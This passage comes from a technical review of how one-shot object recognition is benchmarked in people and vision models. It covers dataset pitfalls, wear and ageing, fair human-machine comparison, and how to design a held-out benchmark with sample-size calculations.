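The way Das and colleagues chose the photographs probably contributed to CLIP's lower score. For each object, they averaged CLIP's embeddings of all its photographs, then used the photograph closest to the average as the reference image and those furthest from it as the test images. The test images were therefore atypical according to CLIP's embeddings in particular, a problem similar to the one with the rotated objects that EfficientNet had misclassified. Using the most typical photograph as the reference also makes the task easier for every model than it would be in real use, where a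 user's only photograph of a mug may not be the most typical one.

### Scores that do not transfer between papers

PODS (Personal Object Discrimination Suite) has 100 objects and four sets of test images, each with a different kind of change from the training images. *Personalized Representation from Personalized Generation*, which introduced PODS, used an image generator to make extra pictures of each object and then fine-tuned an encoder to tell that object from others of its category.

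Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Vision via Visual In-Context Learning*, tried a different approach, PICO, on the same objects. They arrange four panels in a square: the reference photograph, the same photograph with the object marked, the test photograph and an empty panel, which an image generator fills in. They adapted the generator with only 315 examples of 27 visual tasks, and 40 of those examples involved outlines.

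The table gives mean overlap from their tests, each with one reference image.

| Method | PerSeg | PODS | PerMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 91.0% | 68.7% | 49.5% |
| PerSAM | 90.5% | 67.5% | 51.8% |
| SegGPT | 95.8% | 65.2% | 77.9% |
| PDM | 30.0% | 26.4% | 23.6% |

PDM scored 30.0% on PerSeg in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 95.4% in Nguyen and colleagues' table. The method produces a map of likely locations, and its score presumably depends on how a researcher turns the map into an outline. Passing PDM's result to PerSAM raised Jiang and colleagues' score to 50.1%. A difference of a few points between two papers therefore doesn't show which method recognises objects better.

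SegGPT's results show that similar distractors are not enough to make a test hard. PerMIS has about three objects of the same category in each picture, nearly as many as PerMultiSeg, but SegGPT scored 77.9% on PerMIS and only 29.3% on PerMultiSeg. PerMIS takes its pictures from videos, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the reference and test images are often nearly the same frame. A method can then find the right object because the object still faces the same way and is next to the same things, so a useful test needs a real change between the two images as well as similar distractors.

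### Animals on different days

Wildlife researchers photograph the same animals over long periods, so their records are a natural place to look for the effects of age. The first difficulty is that these photographs tend to come in bursts, such as ten pictures of a giraffe taken within a minute or successive frames from a video. If a random split puts images from the same burst in both the reference and test sets, a model can match the light and the bushes rather than the animal.

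*WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), a collection of photographs of about 10,000 individual animals, splits dated photographs into training and test sets by time. Where photographs have no dates, it treats those that look very similar as a single observation and puts them all in the same set. The second method also removes some fair test images, since an animal can look much the same on two different days.

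Dividing photographs by date can still leave shared backgrounds, because a fixed camera beside a waterhole photographs the same rocks in June and December. The usual remedy is to ignore matches between pictures from the same camera, but *Adaptive High-Frequency Transformer for Diverse Wildlife Re-Identification* (2024) reports that most wildlife datasets do not record which camera took each picture, so its evaluation counts every correct match.

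A date split also doesn't test ageing, because it only guarantees that the two photographs were taken on different days, which might be consecutive. To measure ageing, researchers would have to group the errors by the time between the photographs and include the same individuals in every group. Otherwise, the five-year group might contain mostly long-lived animals with bold markings and the one-week group mostly plain ones, and errors could appear to fall with time.

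Someone has to decide which photographs show the same animal. If that person relies on the markings, they will record an animal that has changed beyond recognition as a new individual, and the failure to recognise it will never count as an error. Animals will then seem more recognisable over time than they are. Tags, genetic samples or continuous observation would avoid this, because they identify the animal without its picture.

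### Faces over the years

For human faces, documents can establish identity independently of the photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on large collections of official photographs, and it has grouped some results by the number of years between the photographs being compared. These tests are one-shot when the software has only one earlier photograph of the person. But the software has trained on many other faces, so the results are weak evidence about recognition of unfamiliar kinds of object.

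People usually find it much easier to match photographs of someone they know than photographs of a stranger. They have seen the familiar face with different expressions, in different light and often at different ages, so their invariance is example-based. A mother who recognises her adult son in a school photograph watched him grow up, so her success is not evidence that someone who doesn't know him could match the school photograph to a recent one. The pot trial corresponds to matching photographs of an unfamiliar face.

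For an observer who does not know the person, the hardest photograph to match to an adult is one from childhood. Two five-year-olds who look alike may grow in different ways, so even an observer who knows how faces generally grow can rule out some adults but often cannot be sure of the right one.

Distractors must match the target's age at the time of the test. If the reference image shows a child of five and the test takes place ten years later, an observer can reject a 40-year-old man by estimating his age, without recognising anybody. A fair distractor would be another fifteen-year-old, ideally one who at five looked like the child in the reference image.

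The object benchmarks cannot show whether people or software do better on such a test, or how fast each gets worse as years pass. PerMultiSeg, PerVA and the IPLoc-ID tests do not group their results by elapsed time.

### Objects that fold, crumple or break

The photographs in PerVA come from ObjectsWithStateChange, a collection that Sarkar and Kak (2024) describe in *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations*. The collection has 11,328 smartphone photographs of 331 household objects in different states, such as an umbrella open or folded, a shirt hung up or in a heap, and a tomato whole or chopped.

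For each object, Sarkar and Kak put about three quarters of the states in the training set and kept the rest for testing. The model has to recognise a shirt, for example, in a state it has never seen that shirt in, but it has already seen the shirt in several other states, in about 24 photographs. This test is closer to example-based invariance than to one-shot recognition.

A change of state can alter each object's appearance and also make different objects look alike. Sarkar and Kak show two red T-shirts and a red towel that become indistinguishable once crumpled. In Sorscher and colleagues' terms, the objects' clouds of embeddings overlap, so adding reference images would not remove all the errors.

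To deal with this, they trained the model first on easy pairs of objects and then on pairs whose embeddings were closer together. The change improved recognition of the particular object by 7.9% over the best earlier method. Both methods train on many photographs, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has one photograph of the flat shirt and has to find the same shirt crumpled.

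PerVA comes closer to that estimate because it gives each model one reference image. But its test images were selected for being unlike the average photograph, whatever the reason. A picture could qualify because the shirt was folded, the room was dark or the camera was behind the shirt. The 68.5% for DINOv2 combines all of these cases.

Evidence that people can discount such changes is also limited. Schmidt and Fleming's students could tell when other materials had been crumpled, and an observer who can tell this of a shirt might ignore the creases and attend to the colour, the collar and the print. Schmidt and Fleming did not test whether observers do this, and Spröte and Fleming's evidence of recognition covers only bending.

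Folding an umbrella is reversible but wear, such as a chipped rim, is not, so Anselmi and colleagues' group argument does not extend to wear. Most of the state changes in Sarkar and Kak's collection are also reversible. Chopping a tomato is an exception, but it is a sudden change, unlike the gradual loss of material that wears down a coin.

### Wear as a clue

In PerMultiSeg, wear is one of the few things that distinguish the right mug from the others. A scuff beside the handle makes the mug easier to find if the reference image already shows the scuff, but one that appears later can mislead an observer.

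When two mugs are new and come from the same box, a photograph of one contains nothing that distinguishes it from the other. A year later, scratches make the mugs easy to tell apart side by side, but the old photograph still does not show which one it depicts. No observer could match it to the right mug at better than chance, yet a benchmark that included this test would count the failure against the observer.

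If the mug already has marks, the old photograph can be very informative, even when some of the marks have gone. Suppose it shows three scuffs, each with an 80% chance of remaining visible after a year, and that another mug has a 5% chance of a similar scuff in any one of those places. The observer finds exactly two of the three on a candidate. The probability of that is

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384

if the candidate is the same mug, and

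3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007

if it is a different one. The observation is about 54 times more likely with the same mug. The calculation assumes that the scuffs come and go independently, which they would not if somebody polished the whole mug.

The same conflict should arise with other worn objects, in different proportions. The sole of a shoe collects cuts that distinguish it from others, then loses them as the tread wears away. A coin mostly loses detail, since rubbing flattens the date and the portrait. A painted sign may fade evenly, so its layout survives long after its colours have changed. A single figure for "robustness to wear" would combine these largely unrelated losses.

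Repeated photographs of shoe soles, coins or signs could be suitable if each item were identified by something other than its appearance. To test one-shot recognition, a researcher would show the observer one early photograph of an item and ask for the same item in later photographs, among others that had worn for just as long. The benchmarks here do not include this test. PerMultiSeg reports separate results for covered objects, cluttered scenes and overexposed pictures, but not for worn objects.

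Controlled experiments on altered pictures offer a little more evidence. People outscored all of the best models on Lee and DiCarlo's pictures with blur or deleted pixels. Blur somewhat resembles the softened detail of a worn coin, but real rubbing removes the raised parts first. Deleting pixels also differs from removing a whole part, such as a handle. Tür and colleagues did remove whole parts, but their task was to name the object, not to identify the individual object.

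There is almost no direct one-shot evidence on wear. This line of benchmarks lacks the experiments needed to tell whether people or models are good or bad at recognising worn objects.

### Separating time from the camera

A collection of old photographs cannot by itself show whether ageing lowers accuracy, because a picture from ten years ago was usually also taken with an older camera, in a different room, with the subject facing another way. If accuracy is lower after ten years than after one, the cause might be ageing or the old camera's lower resolution.

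Sarkar and Kak's collection has the same problem with states, because an object's test images differ from its training images in state, background and pose at once. For example, no set of test images shows a shirt still flat, as in training, but on a new table, so we cannot calculate the loss due to crumpling.

Matched pairs from the same day provide the missing comparison. For example, a researcher could photograph a set of mugs in a kitchen and, on the same day, in an office with a different camera, then photograph them again in both places a year later. The kitchen photograph from the first day is always the reference image. The accuracies in the table are invented to show the calculation.

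| Test image | What has changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First day, kitchen, second photograph | Almost nothing | 98% |
| First day, office | Setting | 90% |
| One year later, kitchen | Wear | 88% |
| One year later, office | Setting and wear | 70% |

In the same-day office photographs, the new setting alone lowers the score by 8 points. With the setting held constant, wear lowers it by 10 points in the kitchen and 20 in the office. An ordinary collection would contain only the office photographs taken after wear, and perhaps the same-day kitchen photographs. Anyone comparing those two sets would find a robustness gap of 28 points and might attribute all of it to wear.

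The combined loss need not equal the sum of the two separate losses. Here the separate losses are 8 and 10, which sum to 18, but the combined loss is 28. This could happen if poor office light hid the few scuffs that still identified a mug. A study that measured wear only in good, constant light would miss the extra loss.

Comparing photographs of a mug taken a year apart shows the effect of wear only if the kitchen setup stays the same. The researcher has to keep the same camera, lamp and mug position, or record them well enough to recreate them. As a further check, the researcher can buy two mugs of each kind, use one and store the other in a cupboard. The stored mug hardly wears, so if observers also find it harder to recognise after a year, something about the photography has changed.

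A researcher using an existing archive can't go back and take the missing pictures, but can look for same-day pairs that differ in the same respects as the pairs taken years apart. If two portraits were taken ten years apart, one with an old camera and one with a new one, the comparison would be two portraits taken on one day with the same two camera models and a similar difference in pose and lighting. If no such pair exists because the old camera had gone out of use, someone could still find a working copy of it and photograph people with both cameras today.

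Matching can remove only recorded differences. Hairstyles, glasses and make-up also change over ten years, and whether these changes count as ageing depends on the definition. They probably should count in a test of everyday recognition, but they should not in a test of whether a model has learned how faces age. In that second test, the same-day portraits would also have to include a change of glasses.

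Photographs collected over several years also tend to include too few severe changes, because people throw away mugs that lose their handles and are more likely to keep photographing a dog that stays healthy. Accuracy after several years will therefore look better than it would if everything photographed at the start were still included. A researcher who planned the photographs in advance could avoid part of this bias by keeping the broken mugs and photographing them too.

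## Which differences between people, animals and models limit the comparison

Matched photographs can separate the effect of wear from that of a new camera, but they don't make two observers comparable. If a person finds the right pot more often than a model does, the person may be better at recognising changed objects, or may have had more practice, more time or a clearer question.

### Performance and competence

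Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Developmental psychologists rely on this distinction. For example, babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. In puppet shows, which require no skill with the hands, babies look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface.

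The same reasoning can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

Firestone suggests three ways to make tests of people and machines fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models. The distinction also matters for vision-language models, because in Gopinath and colleagues' work the encoders captured a picture's angle even though the complete models could not report it.

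Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, propose a checklist:

1. Isolate the property of interest, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Align the test conditions, and state any differences that remain.
3. Do not assume that a mechanism that is enough for a task is also necessary for it.
4. Check whether the finding holds for other tasks and images.
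5. Resist the assumption that a machine solves a task as a person would.

One of their own experiments shows why the last point matters. They trained ResNet-50 to tell pictures with a closed outline from pictures with an open one. It scored 99.95%, while people scored 88.39%. But when the lines changed colour or width, its accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people did as well with white lines as with black ones.

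A second network, BagNet, could use only patches of a picture 33 pixels wide, so it could not follow a whole outline. It still reached nearly 90% accuracy. A short line with a loose end appeared only in pictures with an open outline, so finding one was enough to tell open from closed. ResNet-50 seems to have used a different cue, since the two networks failed on different variations.

### Test images chosen with one observer

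The choice of test images can create a difference between observers. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share who succeeded fell by 0.71 on average, while the accuracy of machine-vision models on the same images fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

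However, the researchers had found these images by searching for the point at which people fail. When Funke and colleagues ran a similar search for the point at which BagNet fails, the network's drop was 0.99.

This procedure always produces some drop, because it searches for the step at which an observer goes from success to failure. The 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that BagNet and people process images alike. It does undermine the original contrast, because observers show a sharp drop on their own images but not necessarily on another observer's.

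Choosing test images because one observer found them hard biases the comparison against that observer. Ollikka and colleagues' test was biased against networks in this way, because a network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing test images at random, or by taking equal numbers of hard cases from people and from models.

### Experience before the single example

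"One-shot" describes only the last step of learning for both people and image models. An adult who sees one photograph of a pot has already spent decades walking around solid objects, looking at them with two eyes and turning them over by hand. A typical image model has instead trained on an enormous number of separate pictures.

Research on infants suggests what the earlier steps might contribute. The psychologist Mervis kept a diary of the things her one-year-old son saw that his family called "duck". He mostly saw a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such a narrow range is typical.

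Researchers used recordings from head cameras worn by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months at 87 mealtimes. In 11,549 images, they identified each individual object from eight categories, including cups and chairs. On average, the most common object in a category made up 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the three most common made up 78%. Images of the same cup were often very similar but sometimes very different, as when the cup was upside down or mostly hidden.

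Ramirez and colleagues then trained three networks from scratch on small sets of pictures. Some sets had many views of a few individuals and fewer views of the rest, as in the infants' recordings. Others had the same number of pictures of each individual. Networks trained on the uneven sets were slightly better at recognising the category of individuals that were not in the training set. This held for all three networks and for both animal faces and rendered objects.

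Ramirez and colleagues suggest that learning how one cup's appearance varies teaches an observer something about how another cup's appearance will vary. Similarly, Miller and colleagues used variations in the letter A to recognise digits. If Ramirez and colleagues are right, an adult's success with one photograph of a new pot depends partly on thousands of views of a few familiar ones. The evidence is indirect because the networks had to recognise categories, not individual objects. The researchers have also not yet tested whether the uneven mix helps infants.

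Studies of older children can show how much further experience adds to robustness. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber et al., 2022) concluded that children are like small adults but unlike large neural networks. If so, decades of practice are probably not the main source of adults' robustness. But children have also had years of sight, so the result does not show what an observer could do without visual experience.

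Counting images does not show whether people or models have had more practice. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that one SWAG network trained on 3.6 billion images. The best vision-only network in Ollikka and colleagues' test came from the same family. At the ten images a second that Pandey and colleagues assumed for newborn animals, a person awake for 16 hours a day would see 3.6 billion images in about 17 years. At one image per glance, or roughly three a second, it would take 57 years. A person's images are also far more repetitive than a model's, but they come with depth and movement.

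Experience is hard to rule out as an explanation, even for a difference between people and networks that Firestone considers real. In some visual puzzles, the observer has to work out from examples that the rule is whether two shapes are the same. People needed six examples for one such puzzle, while the best network that Kim and colleagues tested was still near chance after a million.

Those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues used the much deeper ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, and with 28,000 examples it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles in the set. People needed far fewer examples, but they came to the puzzles after a lifetime of comparing things, so the result does not show that people would learn faster than the network if both started with no experience.

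Earlier experience can favour either people or models. Handling solid objects gives people an advantage over a network trained on separate photographs. But if a model was trained on pictures from across the internet, its training data may include the objects that are new to the human participants.

No experiment can remove differences in prior visual experience when it tests adults, because researchers cannot control everything a person has seen, as they can for a chick. They can measure part of the effect of experience by training otherwise identical models on different material, for example one on separate photographs and another on several views of each scene. Testing children of several ages on the same new objects would provide similar evidence about people.

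### Time, sharpness and detail

Exposure time has no direct equivalent for a standard network, so researchers who study rapid recognition limit how long people see each picture. For example, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, time for a single glance, and then a noise pattern to interrupt further processing.

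"Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision" tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including silhouettes, sketches and noisy photographs. The best networks matched or outscored people on most of the sets. This is good evidence that the networks could match people who only glance at a picture, but not that they could match people who have time to look properly. People were much better at recognising the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' study when they had no time limit.

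Showing people images only briefly favours models. The simplest remedy is to test people both with and without a time limit and report both scores. A vision-language model that reasons in writing before answering can also spend longer on a difficult picture, so researchers should state how much written reasoning they allowed.

Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network receives the whole image at the same resolution. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this difference by using small images. Each was 224 pixels wide and covered 3 degrees of the visual field, so a pixel covered about 0.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), which is close to the finest detail a person with normal sight can make out.

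Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a simulated retina and then searched for small changes to pictures that would still fool the networks. Changes that made the networks classify a cat as a dog also made the cat look more like a dog to people, who often made the same mistake after a brief look. Firestone takes this as evidence that some differences between people and machines come from the eye rather than from later processing.

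Wichmann and Geirhos think people often read too much into this experiment. It used pairs of similar categories, such as cabbage and broccoli, and participants were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered pictures. The pictures also covered up to 14.2 degrees of visual angle, while the sharpest part of human vision covers about 2. The experiment therefore shows that people can share some of the networks' errors when they can barely see the picture, but it is weak evidence about ordinary viewing.

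Low resolution can put models at a disadvantage. All the networks in Geirhos and colleagues' test took pictures 224 pixels wide. If a photograph of a mug is 2,000 pixels wide and a chip on the rim covers 10 of them, shrinking the photograph to 224 leaves the chip about one pixel wide. A person looking at the original then has information that the model lacks. Researchers can easily remove this difference by showing people the reduced picture.

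### Memory, wording, rewards and tools

The delay in the pot trial puts people at a disadvantage, because they have to remember a photograph that a computer can store. The disadvantage probably grows with the delay.

Researchers can measure this disadvantage by giving people a second version of the test in which the reference photograph stays on the screen. They can also test a model both ways, once with only a stored embedding of the reference and once processing the reference together with each test image. Without both versions, a gap between people and models could reflect a difference in memory rather than in tolerance to the transformation.

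Fixed lists of labels put models at a disadvantage in some tests. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of a thousand labels, even for a pattern of grey bars that a person would just describe. Some networks confidently label such a pattern "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label and one or more others from the same list, people picked the network's label more often than chance.

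The pot trial avoids this problem because the observer chooses a picture instead of a name. But a vision-language model still has to understand a written question, so a wrong answer may come from the wording. Researchers can try several wordings and compare the encoder's embeddings directly. If comparing embeddings gives the right pot but the written answer is wrong, the failure comes after the encoder.

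Animals need rewards instead of instructions. Firestone notes that a fair test often requires different rewards, such as water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults. Training creates a larger difference, because a person can start after reading one sentence, while a rat may need hundreds of rewarded trials. Those trials give the rat much longer to study the objects, but also more chances to find a simple cue such as brightness.

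One remedy is to train every observer through feedback, as Lee and DiCarlo did with people and models. Rats could do a similar task with two touch panels, but they would still need more trials. Researchers should therefore teach them the procedure with other objects first and introduce the new pair only for the test.

A model with image-editing tools has a different advantage. It could rotate the reference photograph in 36 steps of 10 degrees and compare each version with the test image, then do the same for size. Its score would show that it can search through edited versions, but not that its embeddings tolerate rotation. These tools would help much less with rotation in depth. Researchers can remove this difference by turning the tools off or giving people buttons to rotate and enlarge the picture.

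People's scores may also overstate their ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of measuring other systems against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Han and colleagues excluded people who did poorly on the easiest condition, and Lee and DiCarlo adjusted people's scores for lapses of attention but did not adjust the models' scores. Such steps are reasonable for measuring human vision at its best, but they make the comparison less fair if the model's score includes every failure to follow instructions.

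### Equal accuracy from different methods

Even in a fair test, equal accuracy would not show that people and models recognise objects in the same way. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two work differently.

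Malhotra and colleagues added single pixels to photographs so that the pixel indicated the category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixel, even when people could hardly see it.

A single score can hide differences between models and animals. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour in people and monkeys. Some of its data come from monkeys that saw objects in many sizes, positions and orientations, but the benchmark averages over all these variations. A network's score therefore doesn't show whether it handles orientation as a monkey does.

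Bowers and colleagues call for experiments that change one thing at a time and could prove a model wrong. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post that supports their case, describes an experiment that swaps an object's upper and lower parts. People then classify the object differently, but the network does not. *MindSet* (2024) provides image sets for running many such psychological experiments on networks.

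This objection also applies to the pot trial. If the correct pot and the distractor have different parts, a model could choose the correct one without representing how the parts fit together. Adding a distractor with the same handles and spout in different places would test whether the model represents their arrangement.

Wichmann and Geirhos compare errors as well as accuracy. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, different people often failed on the same pictures. Even the best networks' error consistency with people was only about half the level between people. Ollikka and colleagues' results lack this comparison.

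Wichmann and Geirhos also cite a test of new viewpoints in which most networks' accuracy fell from 70–80% to below 20%. The researchers had searched for viewpoints that would be difficult for networks, so the size of the drop does not apply to ordinary changes of view. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

It is unclear whether networks are becoming more like people as they improve. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on much more data often brought networks' errors closer to people's. Linsley and Serre (2023) argue in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that networks' strategies are growing less like people's as networks become more accurate. Both claims predate the leading models of 2026, and Wichmann and Geirhos describe their own verdict as a snapshot in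 time.

They also warn against reading too much into one network's failure, because another design or training set might have succeeded. A single success, however, proves that a network can do the task. VGGT's result on MOCHI is such a success, whether or not VGGT matches objects the way people do.

### Which differences matter for which purpose

A museum that wants software to find stolen pots in auction photographs needs to know how often the software is right on such photographs, so the test does not have to give people and the software equal conditions. If the software will have an image-editing tool in practice, testing it without the tool would make it look less reliable than it is.

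A claim that a model learns objects as people do is about why the model gets its score. Any remaining difference between the model and people could also explain why their scores match or differ.

The table ranks the differences for each purpose, with 1 as the most serious. The ranking is a judgement about how much each difference could still mislead a careful researcher.

| Difference | Is the model reliable? | Does it learn as people do? |
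|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of test images | 2 | 3 |
| Tools | 3 | 8 |
| Image resolution and sharpness | 4 | 7 |
| Wording and labels | 5 | 6 |
| Memory or side-by-side comparison | 6 | 5 |
| Exposure time and eye movements | 7 | 4 |
| Rewards or instructions | 8 | 2 (animals only) |

Earlier experience ranks first in both the reliability and learning columns. A reliability test can mislead if the model has already seen the test objects, because it may do worse on new ones. A claim about learning has to account for all earlier experience, including a person's years of handling solid objects.

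Tools rank high for reliability because a test without them may not represent how the software will be used. They rank last for the other purpose because an experimenter can turn them off. Exposure time hardly matters for the museum's software, but it has a large effect on people's scores. Memory and earlier experience are harder to rank because none of these experiments measures their effect on the pot trial.

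If the museum wants to replace a member of staff with the software, it also needs people's scores, measured under working conditions rather than equal ones. The employee should have the full-size photographs and as much time as the job allows, and the software should have its usual tools. Showing each photograph for only 200 milliseconds would reveal very little about which of them would find more stolen pots.

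## How to build a held-out benchmark

A benchmark designer cannot change what a model was trained on, but can make new test material. Material is held-out if the model's developers used it in neither training nor tuning.

### What to hold out

A designer can hold out images, objects, categories, kinds of transformation, or combinations of these. The choice determines what a good score means.

| Held out | Example | What a good score supports |
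|---|---|---|
| Images | New photographs of a pot from the training data | The model recognises a known object in a new picture |
| Objects | A newly made pot | The model can learn an individual object from the reference image |
| Categories | A newly made object of an unfamiliar kind | The model can do so without having learned how that kind of object varies |
| Kinds of transformation | Scratches, for a model trained only on undamaged objects | The model tolerates a change it has not practised |
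| Combinations | A turned and scratched pot, for a model that has met each change only separately | The model copes when familiar changes occur together |

If a benchmark holds out only images, a model could score well through example-based invariance, so a test of one-shot recognition has to hold out at least the objects. The easiest way to guarantee that a model has not seen the objects is to use ones made after its training ended.

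Holding out a category is harder because a class missing from the experimenter's training set can still have been covered in the model's pretraining data. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), a paper on adapting CLIP from a few examples, cites work by Kravets and colleagues showing that CLIP's training data leaks information about the benchmark classes.

Holding out a kind of transformation requires control over the training, which Bennequin and colleagues had because they trained their own models. If a commercial model's training data is secret, nobody outside the company can show that the data contained no images of scratched pots.

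If a test holds out the category, the transformation and their combination all at once, success is strong evidence of robustness, but failure is hard to interpret because any of the three could have caused it. The designer should therefore include easier versions in which only one of them is new.

### Making the objects

To test whether a model can recognise an individual object from one photograph after the object has changed, a designer needs held-out objects made in pairs of look-alikes, such as two pots whose spouts differ slightly in height. Each object in a pair should be the right answer in half of the trials, so that its appearance doesn't reveal which one is the distractor.

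A program generates the rendered objects by choosing their shapes at random, including the width of the body and the position of each handle. It should not start from 3D models that are already online. It can produce thousands of pairs and rotate each object by exactly 30 degrees.

However, objects generated by the same program share a style. If the designer publishes the program, developers can train on as many of its objects as they like, and the private test will no longer measure how well a model recognizes unfamiliar kinds of objects. Generating the test objects with a second, unpublished program that produces different shapes would avoid this.

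Real objects take longer to make but have flaws, reflections and shadows that a program may leave out. The designer could ask potters to make the pairs by hand, or 3D-print and paint unpublished designs. Mugs from a shop are risky because the training data may include the seller's photographs of the same product. Each object needs a number on its underside, hidden from the camera, so that nobody has to identify it from a photograph.

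A benchmark should report results for rendered and real objects separately. A model might do well on rendered pots because their edges are clean, and an average over both sets would hide its difficulty with real pots.

### The reference image and the changes

The designer records one reference image of each object from a random direction, along with the camera, distance, angle and lighting. A random direction will sometimes hide the only feature that distinguishes the two pots. With rendered objects, the program can check for this by drawing both pots from the reference viewpoint and counting the pixels that differ. If no pixels differ, the reference image cannot show which pot is which, and the designer should report that trial separately.

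Each change then needs to be applied at several strengths, as in Lee and DiCarlo's tests. For example, the pots could turn by 30, 60 and 90 degrees. A program can make these turns exactly, and a photographer can use a turntable marked in degrees. To make a real pot smaller in the picture, the photographer can move the camera back, which also slightly alters the perspective, or resize the photograph, which changes only the size.

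The right pot and the distractor must go through the same transformation. Some distractors should have a different kind of part, such as a curved spout instead of a straight one, and others should differ only in a measurement, such as the spout's height. Biederman and Bar's results suggest that rotation will make differences in measurement much harder to detect, so a single average score would depend on the proportion of each kind of distractor.

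The untransformed control should be a second photograph taken in the same conditions, because a copy of the reference file would be too easy to match.

Five changes at three strengths require 15 transformed photographs of each object, plus one reference and one control. For 200 pairs of objects, that makes 6,800 photographs, or about 113 hours of work at one a minute. This is feasible with real objects, but the time required is a good reason to try the design on rendered objects first.

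### Producing wear

The designer should apply wear last because it is irreversible. After taking all the other photographs, they damage the objects in stages and photograph them after each stage with the same camera and lamp.

For abrasion, a machine could rub each pot with the same grade of sandpaper under a fixed weight for 50, 200 and 800 strokes. A small steel ball dropped from a set height could chip the rim, and an ultraviolet lamp could fade the paint. The designer should choose the places to damage at random, so nobody unconsciously spares the features that identify a pot. The distractor gets the same number of strokes or impacts.

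The log for each stage should record:

- the object's number, the date and the tool
- the part of the object treated, and the number of strokes, impacts or hours
- the object's weight before and after
- the share of the visible surface that has changed, measured from photographs or a 3D scan

The weight measures damage independently of how recognisable the pot still is. It is not enough on its own, because losing a gram from the spout removes the best clue, while the same loss from the base may be invisible.

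Sandpaper probably wears a pot more evenly than years of use would. To check whether this matters, the designer could lend some of the pairs to cafés for a year and compare the results. A program can also simulate worn edges, but the images are only as realistic as the program's rules, so simulated wear is useful as an extra condition but a poor substitute for real wear.

### Calibrating on people

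Before the main test, people should try a set of pairs that the designer will not use again. If they get only 60% of the untransformed controls right, the distractors are too similar. If they get everything right at the strongest transformation, the test cannot measure how much the transformation affects them. In either case, the designer adjusts the general settings, such as the difference in spout height, and applies them to the test pairs.

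The designer should not remove individual test pairs because people failed them, since that would bias the comparison against the model.

The people tested should also resemble the population that the benchmark is meant to describe. The makers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

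Each person should see each pair only once, because a second trial would no longer test learning from one image. With 15 transformed conditions and one control, the designer can divide the participants into 16 groups. Each group sees each pair in only one condition, and across the groups every pair appears in all 16. The designer can test a model on every pair in all 16 conditions if the model keeps nothing between trials.

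The designer may also set the strength of each kind of change so that people lose the same amount of accuracy on all of them. This makes it easy to see which changes are unusually hard for a model. But the human results then can't show which change is hardest for people, because the designer has made the changes equally hard for them.

### How many objects

Suppose an observer recognises 90% of objects without a change and 80% with one. The number of independent objects needed in each condition to detect the difference is approximately

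n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

| Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change | Objects per condition |
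|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 682 |
| 90% | 80% | about 196 |
| 90% | 70% | about 59 |

The formula assumes that the two conditions use different objects. If they use the same objects, the test may need fewer. In the best case, whenever the observer misses an object in the control, it also misses that object after the change, and about 71 objects are enough. If failures in the two conditions are unrelated, the test still needs 196. The designer will not know beforehand which case applies, so 196 is a sensible target.

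When the objects come in pairs of look-alikes, the benchmark should have 196 pairs, because trials on the two pots in a pair depend on the same small difference between them.

Comparing two observers' robustness gaps takes more objects than measuring one gap. If people's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and a model's falls from 90% to 75%, their gaps differ by 10 points. Detecting that difference takes about 325 objects per condition if every condition uses separate objects, because all four accuracies are uncertain.

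Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. With nine kinds of change at four strengths, as in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, testing each combination at the 5% level would produce one or two significant differences on average even if none existed. Dividing the 5% by the 36 comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, but raises the number of objects needed from 196 to about 408.

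### Why more views do not replace more objects

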